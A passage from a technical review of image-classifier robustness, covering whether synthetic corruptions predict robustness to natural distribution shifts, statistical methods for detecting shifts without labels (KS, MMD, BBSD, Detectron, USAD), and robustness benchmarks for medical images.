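| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |

Both video columns are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. In the last one, noise and contrast have opposite signs, so averaging them loses information. Robustness to Gaussian noise, the most popular synthetic shift, is almost useless for predicting robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

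Brightness looks much better, but it is the best of dozens of candidates, some of which would score well by luck. Its correlations also fall to 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and 0.11 on ObjectNet when the brightened images are not JPEG-compressed, which is a worrying sensitivity to a minor detail.

Averaging over intensities causes a similar problem because it hides changes in the ranking of models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing shifts, includes a test with seven levels of contrast in which the ranking changes from level to level.

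### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to build a better synthetic benchmark. They measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions helped with each of the others. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of transfer into six categories, including spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and colour distortions.

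They next generated thousands of random corruption benchmarks and compared them on 21 models. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' accuracy losses on it and on five natural test sets. For benchmarks with six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. Using three corruptions from each category raised it to 0.748, while using unequal numbers from each category lowered it.

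| Natural test set | Three corruptions from each category | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The balanced benchmarks predict robustness better for renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but worse for ImageNetV2, the dataset in the table most like ordinary new photographs. Laugros and colleagues do not explain this exception.

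All of these correlations are far above the 0.24 from the earlier study, probably in large part because Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy, which depends on clean accuracy, rather than effective robustness. With the invented baseline above, an ordinary network with 80% clean accuracy loses 13.3 points under the shift, while one with 90% loses only 8.2, although both have an effective robustness of zero. The paper describes the models' clean accuracies as comparable, but its list ranges from an ordinary ResNet-18 to a large network trained on Instagram images, which scored about 70% and 84% in Taori and colleagues' tests. The advice to use varied and balanced corruptions still seems sensible, but it remains an open question whether such a benchmark predicts effective robustness.

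### Correlation across models and cause

Even a high correlation across models doesn't show that making a network robust to a corruption will make it better on new photographs. Something else, such as a larger training set, may improve both robustness to the corruption and accuracy on new photographs. One tight cluster of models can also produce much of a correlation. For instance, the adversarially trained models probably account for much of the 0.84 correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to changes between neighbouring video frames.

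Robustness to a synthetic shift can predict robustness to new photographs without causing it. Brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 of any synthetic shift, but training a ResNet-50 on brightness changes only raised its effective robustness there from −0.36 to −0.28 points.

Colour saturation is an even clearer example. Taori and colleagues found that a network trained on saturation changes lost only 1% of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. Across video frames, however, it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. An earlier study of video had found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and accuracy across frames, but it had not fully controlled for clean accuracy.

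A low correlation describes only the methods tested, so a new form of synthetic training could still work. In *CNS-Bench*, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated images with gradual shifts improved its accuracy on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet.

The direct way to test a method's causal effect is to train matched networks with and without it, then compare them at equal clean accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) includes a test of this kind for vision transformers, pairing networks that start from the same random seed. It also reports that the ranking of training methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where a fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three trained to copy another network's attention patterns scored about 71%. The first two figures come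 from single training runs, so the gap between the network trained from scratch and the three that copied attention could be chance.

### Do web-scale models change the answer?

CLIP and similar models were far more accurate on natural shifts than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean that they break the earlier pattern, because the comparison treats ImageNet accuracy as a measure of performance on familiar images, which it isn't for a model trained on the web.

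Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, added a second clean test set, drawn from the web model's own kind of training data. The expected accuracy now depends on both clean accuracies, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images were tested on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Their effective robustness averaged 5.96 points by the old measure and zero by the new one. The new measure also improved the fit to ImageNet-R, from r² = 0.22 to 0.98.

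The CLIP models are better at classifying sketches and renditions than ImageNet networks of equal clean accuracy. The new measure changes only the explanation for this advantage, from a special kind of robustness to familiarity with different images. It also can't be applied to many leading models, because it requires knowing what they were trained on. Two downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION still had about 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R by this measure.

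*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison, with 326 models tested. The table compares CLIP-style models with ordinary supervised networks of matching design. The last three rows give accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| | Ordinary networks | CLIP-style models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81% | 74% |
| Kept under FGSM and PGD attacks | 18% | 10% |
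| Kept under corruptions | 62% | 60% |
| Kept on images in other styles | 56% | 100% |

The CLIP-style models kept almost twice as much of their accuracy on other styles as the other group did, but they were no more robust to corruptions and were less resistant to attacks. Comparing the two groups only by corruption or attack scores would have missed the biggest difference between them. Across all 326 models, robustness to attacks also had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruptions or to other styles.

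This fits the 2020 conclusion but doesn't fully repeat the test. Hesse and colleagues used ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes, which test changes of style more than new photographs. Corruption robustness and style robustness can also improve together. Training transformers on a larger version of ImageNet raised the share of accuracy they kept from 69% to 75% under corruptions and from 61% to 69% on other styles.

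Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, found that synthetic corruptions can help identify which pictures a classifier will get wrong when they are photographed again from a screen or a print. They tested 44 classifiers, 35 of them trained on images with captions, on rephotographed ImageNet pictures. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures it normally got right by its average confidence in the correct class under 18 corruption settings. Under mild recapture conditions, the fifth of the pictures with the lowest average confidence included 67% of the failures from screens and 45% of those from prints. Ranking by confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%.

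Corruptions can therefore help identify which images are fragile for a given model, even if they are a poor way to find the best model for new images. Wei and colleagues also tried to predict each model's overall accuracy on the recaptured pictures. Adding measures of how individual images responded to corruption cut the average prediction error for prints from 3.35 points to 2.25, but didn't help for screens. They didn't test whether corruption accuracy adds anything to clean accuracy, which was the question in 2020.

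Results for web-scale classifiers therefore mostly support the old conclusion that scores on corruptions and attacks are a poor substitute for testing on natural shifts. Web-scale training helps a lot with sketches and renditions, as extra data did for some models in 2020. It would be useful to repeat the original calculation on current models, with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet as targets and a proper control for training data.

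There seems to be no comparable study yet of vision-language models that answer in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contains similar images, but this doesn't show how they handle new kinds of photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) notes that even versions of CLIP designed for robustness had not been rigorously tested on naturally difficult images.

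## Can these shifts be detected without labels?

Measuring accuracy on new images requires correct labels, and most classifiers in use receive images that nobody labels. Without labels, a statistical test can check whether the new images come from the same distribution as the old ones. With 1,000 images, the better tests usually detect heavy noise, large rotations and adversarial changes but mostly miss faint noise. Detecting a shift also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate.

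### Comparing two samples of images

A two-sample test compares a sample of old images from a distribution p with a sample of new images from a distribution q. It measures how different the samples are and converts the result to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if p and q were the same. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, the test raises an alarm. At that level, it gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

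The usual procedure for images has three steps:

1. Reduce every image, old and new, to a few numbers in the same way.
2. Compare the old and new values of each number.
3. Correct for the number of comparisons, and raise an alarm if any difference is still significant.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice for the second step. Let Fₚ(z) be the share of old values that are at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the new values. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these two curves:

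Z = max over z of |Fₚ(z) − F_q(z)|.

For example, suppose the number is the probability a classifier gives to "dog". Five old images have values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.97, and five new ones have 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70. At z = 0.10, three of the five old values are at or below z but none of the new ones are, so the gap is 0.6. No z gives a larger gap, so Z = 0.6. The averages are nearly the same (0.41 and 0.45), but the KS test also responds to the classifier being sure about every old image and unsure about most of the new ones.

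With only five images in each sample, the p-value for Z = 0.6 is 0.36, far from significant. For larger samples of n and m images, it is approximately

2 exp(−2NZ²), where N = nm/(n + m).

With 100 images in each sample, N is 50, and even a gap of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.04.

The gap of 0.2 would be enough for an alarm if the test compared only one number. But a ten-class classifier has ten outputs, and ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests K, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/K to raise an alarm. For ten outputs the limit is 0.005, and the gap of 0.2 no longer raises one.

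The correction sounds severe, but the p-value shrinks so quickly as the gap grows that the required gap increases only slowly. With 100 images in each sample, it is:

| Numbers compared | p-value needed | Gap needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 (classifier outputs) | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 784 (MNIST pixels) | 0.00006 | 0.32 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 pixel values) | 0.00002 | 0.34 |

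The p-value for the slanted sixes in MNIST was far below even the corrected limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ that Rabanser and colleagues used.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers vary together. For example, if two outputs used to rise together and now one falls as the other rises, the distribution of each may be the same as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It uses a similarity score, or kernel, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

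κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s).

Rabanser and colleagues set s to the median distance between images. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average κ between old images) + (average κ between new images) − 2 × (average κ between an old and a new image).

If both samples come from the same distribution, average similarity is about the same within each sample as between them, so the terms in MMD² cancel out. If similarity averages 0.6 within each sample but only 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

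A permutation test converts MMD² into a p-value. It pools the two samples, splits the images at random into two new groups and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a value at least as large as the original. MMD compares every pair of images, so computation grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new images.

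### Using the classifier as a detector

Black-box shift detection (BBSD) compares the classifier's outputs on old and new images, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Zachary Lipton and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for label shift, where it has a theoretical guarantee.

Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of images of class j that the classifier labels as class i. Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so these shares don't change. The share of all predictions that are class i is then

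Cᵢ₁q(1) + Cᵢ₂q(2) + … ,

where q(j) is how common class j is in the new data. If the matrix C is invertible, two different sets of class frequencies can never give the same prediction frequencies. For example, suppose a classifier labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs as cats. If the share of dogs rises from 50% to 70%, the share of "cat" predictions falls from 55% to 41%, and a large enough sample will reveal the change.

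There is no such guarantee for noise, rotation or adversarial changes. Suppose a new camera causes a classifier to label 30 of every 100 cats as dogs and 30 of every 100 dogs as cats, with its usual confidence. If the two animals are equally common, the outputs have the same distribution as before, although many more predictions are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method of reducing images to a few numbers can hide a shift in this way, but they expect this to be rare unless someone arranges it deliberately.

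### The *Failing Loudly* results

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways to do the first two steps, using a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network) as the classifier. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with 10 to 10,000 new images. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| What the test compares | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
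|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | KS | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Classifier's predicted labels | Chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Output of an untrained encoder | MMD | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Output of a domain classifier | Binomial | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

An encoder is a network that compresses each image, here to 32 numbers. Comparing the classifier's probabilities worked best overall. Comparing only its predicted labels was much worse, because an image that goes from 99% "dog" to 55% "dog" keeps the same label. KS tests on separate numbers did about as well as MMD. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues given the heavy correction, but the correction raises the required gap only a little, as the earlier table shows.

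The domain classifier is a second network that learns to tell old images from new ones. Half of the images train it and the other half test it, and accuracy clearly above 50% indicates a shift. With 100 images, it has very little to learn from. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Conformal C2ST*, point out that if the test finds no shift, the distributions may be the same or the network may be too weak to tell them apart. They rank the network's scores instead of counting its correct answers. In a simple example where they moved the boundary between the two groups away from its best position, the accuracy test quickly lost power while the ranking test kept it.

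The next table breaks down the results by shift. The first three columns of results use the classifier's probabilities and KS tests, and the last uses MMD on the untrained encoder.

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
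| Small image transformation | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium image transformation | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large image transformation | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out (fewer images of class 0) | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Medium transformation and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Only class 0, medium transformation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

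Each figure covers 30 trials, one for each combination of two datasets, three affected fractions and five splits, so the 0.10 for small noise means three alarms. If the trials were independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise three or more alarms nearly a fifth of the time even with no shift, so this is hardly evidence of detection.

The paper's text lists medium noise as both easy and hard to detect. The table shows that it is hard, since the best method detected it in only 37% of trials even with 10,000 images. The list of easy shifts probably includes medium noise by mistake in place of the medium image transformation, which is easy to detect but missing from the list.

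Detection also depends heavily on δ, the fraction of images affected. With 1,000 images, the same method detected shifts in 54% of trials when δ was 0.1, 72% when it was 0.5 and 84% when it was 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding single unusual images may work better at the lowest fraction.

All of these figures combine results from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which a conference reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues found odd. The criticism is reasonable, because an average of 0.5 could mean that a test works half the time on both datasets, or always on one and never on the other.

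### The 2026 reproduction

In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reran part of the study to check their tools before testing them on shopping data, and they separated the two datasets. They repeated KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on 32 random combinations of pixels, and MMD. Their average results differed from the original ones by only 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the method.

Pooling the results hid large differences between the datasets. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected the combined shifts in every MNIST trial but in only about 60% of CIFAR-10 trials. MMD detected the knock-out shift in 60% of MNIST trials and 27% of CIFAR-10 trials. Adversarial images were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, both KS methods missed every adversarial case and MMD caught 7%, or one trial out of 15.

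The 0.83 for adversarial images in *Failing Loudly* need not contradict this, because it comes from comparing the classifier's probabilities, which Pullu and colleagues didn't test again. That figure is an average over MNIST and CIFAR-10, so even if the original test caught every adversarial case on MNIST, it must have caught about two thirds of those on CIFAR-10. A test can therefore usually catch a shift or nearly always miss it, depending on which numbers it compares.

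Pixels work so badly here because the attack changes their distributions too little for the KS test to detect, as a rough calculation shows. With 1,000 images in each sample and 3,072 tests, an alarm requires a KS gap of about 0.11. Suppose the values of one pixel are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the images, and the attack changes each by 8/255, or about 0.03. Raising that pixel in every image would produce a gap of only about 0.03. The attack actually raises it in some images and lowers it in others, so most of the effect cancels out.

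BBSD, by contrast, compares the classifier's outputs, which the attack is designed to change. These small changes add up in the output, so many images that used to get a high probability for the right class now get a low one. This can easily produce a gap well above the limit.

Tests on pixels are better at detecting noise. Across all three noise strengths and both datasets in the reproduction, the typical KS test on raw pixels needed 50 images to detect the shift when every image was noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. In the original study, MMD on the untrained encoder also detected large noise more often than BBSD did. A classifier that copes well with noise gives nearly the same outputs with and without it, so a test on those outputs can easily miss the noise. Missing it is sometimes an advantage, since a shift that doesn't change the outputs is less likely to cause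 errors, although the cats and dogs example shows that there are exceptions.

### Detected but harmless

The COIL-100 experiment in *Failing Loudly* compares opposite sides of the same objects and gives a clear example of a real shift that doesn't reduce accuracy. The tests detected this shift, and they detected none when all the views were shuffled together. But the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones, probably because many household objects look much the same from behind.

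*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives an even simpler case. If every MNIST image has blacked-out corners, a detector could learn to spot the change, but a small network still labels nearly 100% of the digits correctly because they are in the middle of the images.

The same shift can also harm one classifier much more than another. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points and a small vision transformer's by 53 points. A test that uses only the images cannot distinguish these cases.

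To judge harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few carefully chosen images:

1. Train a domain classifier to tell old images from new ones.
2. Pick the images that it most confidently identifies as new.
3. Get correct labels for those images from a person or another reliable source.
4. Measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. If it is much lower than on old images, treat the shift as harmful.

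This method classified the medium image transformation on MNIST as harmful and the slant of the MNIST sixes as harmless. Rabanser and colleagues report that the number of labels needed is roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the sample, so 10,000 new images might require only 10 to 100 labels.

The method works better as a warning than as an estimate of accuracy, because it picks the strangest images. Suppose 10% of the new images are altered, and the classifier gets 50% of those right and 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.2%, but if the domain classifier picks only altered images, the measured accuracy is 50%. Labelling 100 randomly chosen images would give an unbiased estimate with a margin of error of about 5 points. The selected images are more useful than random ones for showing a person what has changed.

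Two conference reviewers thought this part of the paper needed more support, and one asked for a discussion of the method's assumptions and failure cases. Rabanser and colleagues describe their work on harm as preliminary.

### Confidence under shift

If a classifier stayed well calibrated under shift, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and nobody would need labels to estimate that accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%.

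Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this idea on several shifts, including MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew, and networks that were well calibrated on ordinary test images were not always well calibrated on shifted ones. Correcting a network's confidence with unshifted images therefore wasn't enough. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better than most alternatives but didn't remove the problem.

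Confidence can still reveal a shift even when it is a poor guide to accuracy, because a detector only needs to know that confidence has changed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built their window-based method on this. It checks a stream of images in groups, called windows, and has a setup stage that runs only once:

1. Score the classifier's confidence on each of 49,000 ordinary photographs. The score is high when nearly all the probability is on one class.
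2. Choose ten confidence thresholds that different shares of these photographs pass. The share above a threshold is its coverage.
3. For each threshold j, calculate a lower bound bⱼ on the coverage to expect from ordinary photographs.
4. For each new window, measure the actual coverage ĉⱼ and add up the shortfalls.

The final score is

V = (1/10) × the sum of (bⱼ − ĉⱼ) over every threshold where ĉⱼ is no higher than bⱼ.

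For example, if 40% of ordinary photographs pass a threshold but only 30% of the images in a new window do, that threshold adds about 0.01 to V. A statistical test checks whether V is significantly above zero. In one example with 1,000 ImageNet-O photographs, the bound for 90% coverage held, and the largest shortfall was near 40% coverage. The shift showed up more clearly as a shortage of very confident predictions than as an excess of very unsure ones.

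The study measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a shifted window as more suspicious than an unshifted one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over all the shifts for a ResNet-50.

| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 78% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| BBSD with KS tests | 61% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| MMD on internal features | 75% | 87% | 83% | 83% |
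| Average confidence | 56% | 71% | 77% | 88% |

The coverage method leads most clearly for small windows, and BBSD catches up once windows reach 1,000 images. Average confidence does worst at most window sizes, probably because higher confidence on some images can cancel out lower confidence on others.

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so these figures are a poor guide to the false-alarm rate in practice. The bounds describe long-run coverage, and coverage in a window of 10 unshifted images could easily fall below them by chance. Anyone using the method on small windows would want to check the false-alarm rate on unshifted images first.

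The method is also faster than the KS tests. It keeps only ten thresholds and their bounds, so a check takes about half a millisecond regardless of the number of reference images. The KS tests took 95 seconds with a simulated million reference images, though some of that time seems avoidable, since a program could sort the reference values once and reuse them.

In the same experiments, zooming out to 90% lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.8 points, yet both the coverage method and BBSD perfectly separated windows of 1,000 zoomed-out images from unshifted ones. With larger windows, more of the alarms will be about shifts that hardly affect accuracy.

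### Looking for disagreement

Ginsberg's Detectron is designed to detect only the shifts that might harm a classifier. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the new images. These two goals conflict when the new images closely resemble the training data, so the new classifiers can't disagree much. Disagreement is easier on unfamiliar images because the training data doesn't determine their labels.

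New classifiers can be trained to disagree somewhat on any images, so the method needs a baseline. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ginsberg trained groups of five classifiers to disagree on 50 unseen images from the original distribution, and repeated this 100 times. The alarm threshold is the amount of disagreement that only 5% of these runs exceeded. He then did the same with images from CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that imitates CIFAR-10, and 83% of the runs exceeded the threshold. That is a high detection rate for a sample of only 50 unaltered photographs.

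The method requires training new networks for each check, which is much more work than comparing outputs. Training also has to stop early, because large networks eventually learn to disagree on every image, old or new, leaving no difference for the test to measure. In Ginsberg's experiments with 100 images, ten batches of training were enough for nearly perfect separation.

Disagreement between classifiers shows that the training data leaves the labels of the new images uncertain, but the original classifier may still get them right. Disagreement is a better indicator of lost accuracy than a difference in pixels, but confirming the loss still requires labels.

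### Telling attacks from other shifts

The most recent detector here was designed for adversarial images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mostly compares where two groups of images are centred, while attacks also change how the images spread out and how stable their features are. (Features are the numbers that a network computes just before its final scores.) Their test combines two statistics:

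- **Variance discrepancy** compares the spread of the features. The spread V of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in it, and the statistic is (V_old − V_new)².
- **Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy** adds random noise to each image several times and records how its features vary. It then uses MMD to compare these patterns of variation between the two groups. Adversarial images are often close to a boundary between classes, so their features should be less stable.

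The test weights the two statistics by how much each varies on clean data and how strongly they are correlated. A permutation test sets the alarm threshold. The table shows how often several tests detected PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 network. Every image in the new batch was adversarial. In the last two rows, the attacker knew about the test and tried to evade it while still causing errors.

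| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of the MMD tests | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| An earlier MMD test for attacks | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| USAD, attacker evading it | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy alone, attacker evading it | 19% | 33% | 61% |

Ten images is far fewer than the hundreds that BBSD needed to detect an attack in *Failing Loudly*, but the two results are not directly comparable. The attacks and budgets differ, and the *Failing Loudly* figures include batches in which only a tenth of the images were adversarial.

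Mixed batches are also much harder for USAD. With a budget of 8/255 and 10% adversarial images, it detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 1% adversarial images, it flagged only 7% of batches of 1,000, hardly more than the 5% expected for clean batches. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when the adversarial share halves, USAD needs about four times as many images to keep the same detection rate. The relevant sample size is again nm/(n + m), which can never exceed the number of reference images. They used only 100 reference images, so enlarging the new batch alone soon stops helping.

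Detecting adversarial images one at a time is hard when they are rare, because false alarms can outnumber the real attacks. If 10 of 1,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 clean images.

A useful attack detector also has to avoid flagging ordinary changes in the images. Zhou and colleagues tested both statistics on 50-image batches from CIFAR-10.1, which they treat as a benign shift. The variance statistic flagged 9.8% of these batches and the covariance statistic flagged 7.8%, while both flagged every batch of PGD images. When they raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, the variance statistic still flagged 99.9% of the PGD batches and the covariance statistic flagged 99.6%.

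Ginsberg calls the same CIFAR-10.1 photographs a harmful shift. Both descriptions are reasonable, since "benign" here means that nobody attacked the images, while "harmful" means that the classifier may make more mistakes. An alarm for CIFAR-10.1 would be useful to a company deciding when to retrain its classifier, but it would be a false alarm for a company looking for attackers.

Zhou and colleagues state that neither statistic responds only to attacks, and they tested just one mild benign shift. Gaussian noise and rotation could also change the spread or stability of a network's features, and USAD might then flag them as attacks. Running USAD on the noise and image-transformation shifts from *Failing Loudly* would show whether it can distinguish attacks from benign shifts.

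## Do the shifts carry over to medical images, sound and text?

Researchers can add Gaussian noise and adversarial changes to medical images, satellite images and sound recordings much as they do to photographs. They can also rotate or zoom any image, but this can change what a medical or satellite image means. Text has no direct equivalent of any of these shifts, so text studies use substitutes such as spelling errors.

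A shift can carry over to new data in three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- **Definition:** a program can apply the same operation to the new data.
- **Realism:** the operation resembles changes that occur in that kind of data.
- **Findings:** results from photographs also hold for the new data.

A program can turn a brain scan upside down, but hospitals may never produce upside-down scans. Even a realistic alteration can give different results on new data, such as a different ranking of networks.

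### What each shift needs

Gaussian noise only makes sense for inputs that are numbers on a scale where adding 5 is a similar change whatever the starting value. Pixel values and sound recordings meet this condition, but words don't, nor do many tables of records, which mix measurements with categories.

Rotation, translation and zoom need a spatial grid, and they must not change the correct label. A sound recording has only one axis, time, so a program can delay it or speed it up but can't rotate it. Speech software often converts sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, but rotating that picture would turn time into frequency.

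Defining an adversarial change requires a measure of how different two inputs are, and any change that is small by this measure must leave the correct answer the same.

| Data | Gaussian noise | Rotation, translation, zoom | Adversarial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, satellite and scientific images | Added to pixel values | Possible, but can change the label | Limited by a pixel norm |
| Sound | Added to the waveform | Only delays and changes of speed | Limited by strength relative to the recording |
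| Text | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent | Limited by number of edits, with a check on meaning |

Satellite images have no natural upright orientation, because a satellite or aircraft can cross an airport in any direction. A 90-degree rotation is a severe shift for photographs of dogs, but it leaves a satellite image looking ordinary. Zoom is riskier because each pixel covers a fixed distance on the ground, so enlarging the picture by 40% makes a 4.5-metre car look 6.3 metres long, about the length of a large van.

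The heart normally points to the left, so a mirrored chest X-ray looks like that of a person with a rare condition that reverses the organs. Similarly, mirroring a drawing of a molecule can make it show a different compound, although rotating it on the page does not. If the task is to draw a box around a tumour, even a small translation of the image changes the correct answer.

### Medical images

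Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, built a medical counterpart to ImageNet-C from 12 datasets covering nine types of imaging. They chose the alterations for each dataset from published work on its typical faults. They applied Gaussian noise to seven datasets, which contain X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and retina photographs. Ultrasound images got speckle noise instead, which comes from scattered sound waves. Slides of tissue and blood got air bubbles and stain deposits but no noise. No dataset got rotations, translations or plain zooms.

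This is evidence that Gaussian noise is realistic for some medical images, but not that image transformations are. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about rotation in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of six fields, including medical imaging, and asked it ten times per field to pick suitable alterations from a list. It consistently chose rotation, brightness and contrast across the fields, and also chose clouds for satellite images. Both studies rely on judgements about what is realistic. Measuring realism would require collecting faulty images from hospitals and comparing them with the simulated ones.

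Many shifts in hospitals are also very different from noise or rotation. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 82 studies, lists changes of scanner, imaging protocol and patient population among the main problems. It gives the example of a pneumonia detector that relies on markers left by an imaging device. Such a detector could fail at a hospital with different equipment even if noise does not reduce its accuracy.

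MedMNIST-C also tests whether findings carry over. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, averaged over the 12 datasets.

| Network | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 78.9% | 72.0% |

On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On MedMNIST-C the ranking reversed, and ResNet-50 made about 1.3 times as many errors as AlexNet. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set might matter, and the smallest of the medical datasets has only 546 training images. But ResNet-50 was also less accurate than AlexNet on clean medical images, so the alterations probably don't explain all of the reversal.

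Training on photographs with one corruption helps mainly with similar corruptions, and the same seems true of medical images. When a ResNet-18 trained on the alterations used in the test, its average AUC (the chance of ranking an image that belongs to a class above one that doesn't) rose by 9.2 points, from 84.1. When the training images left out the whole category of alteration being tested, such as blur, the gain was only 4.0 points. RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method, raised the average AUC by 3.9 points.

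*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers more tasks and does include rotation, scaling and translation. It uses 12 general alterations and 28 specific to medical imaging, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. It sets their intensity by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, using five levels from just below 1 down to about 0.5. This puts different alterations on one scale, but the scale is imperfect because the score compares images position by position. A slight translation can lower it a lot without making the picture any harder to read.

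The drop in performance depended heavily on the task. Gaussian noise cut accuracy by 32.6 points for vision-language models lightly fine-tuned to locate something in an image. Captions from models without fine-tuning lost less than 7% of their score under all the alterations. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 36 points from 67%, while GPT-4o-mini and the three medical models each lost less than 8 points.

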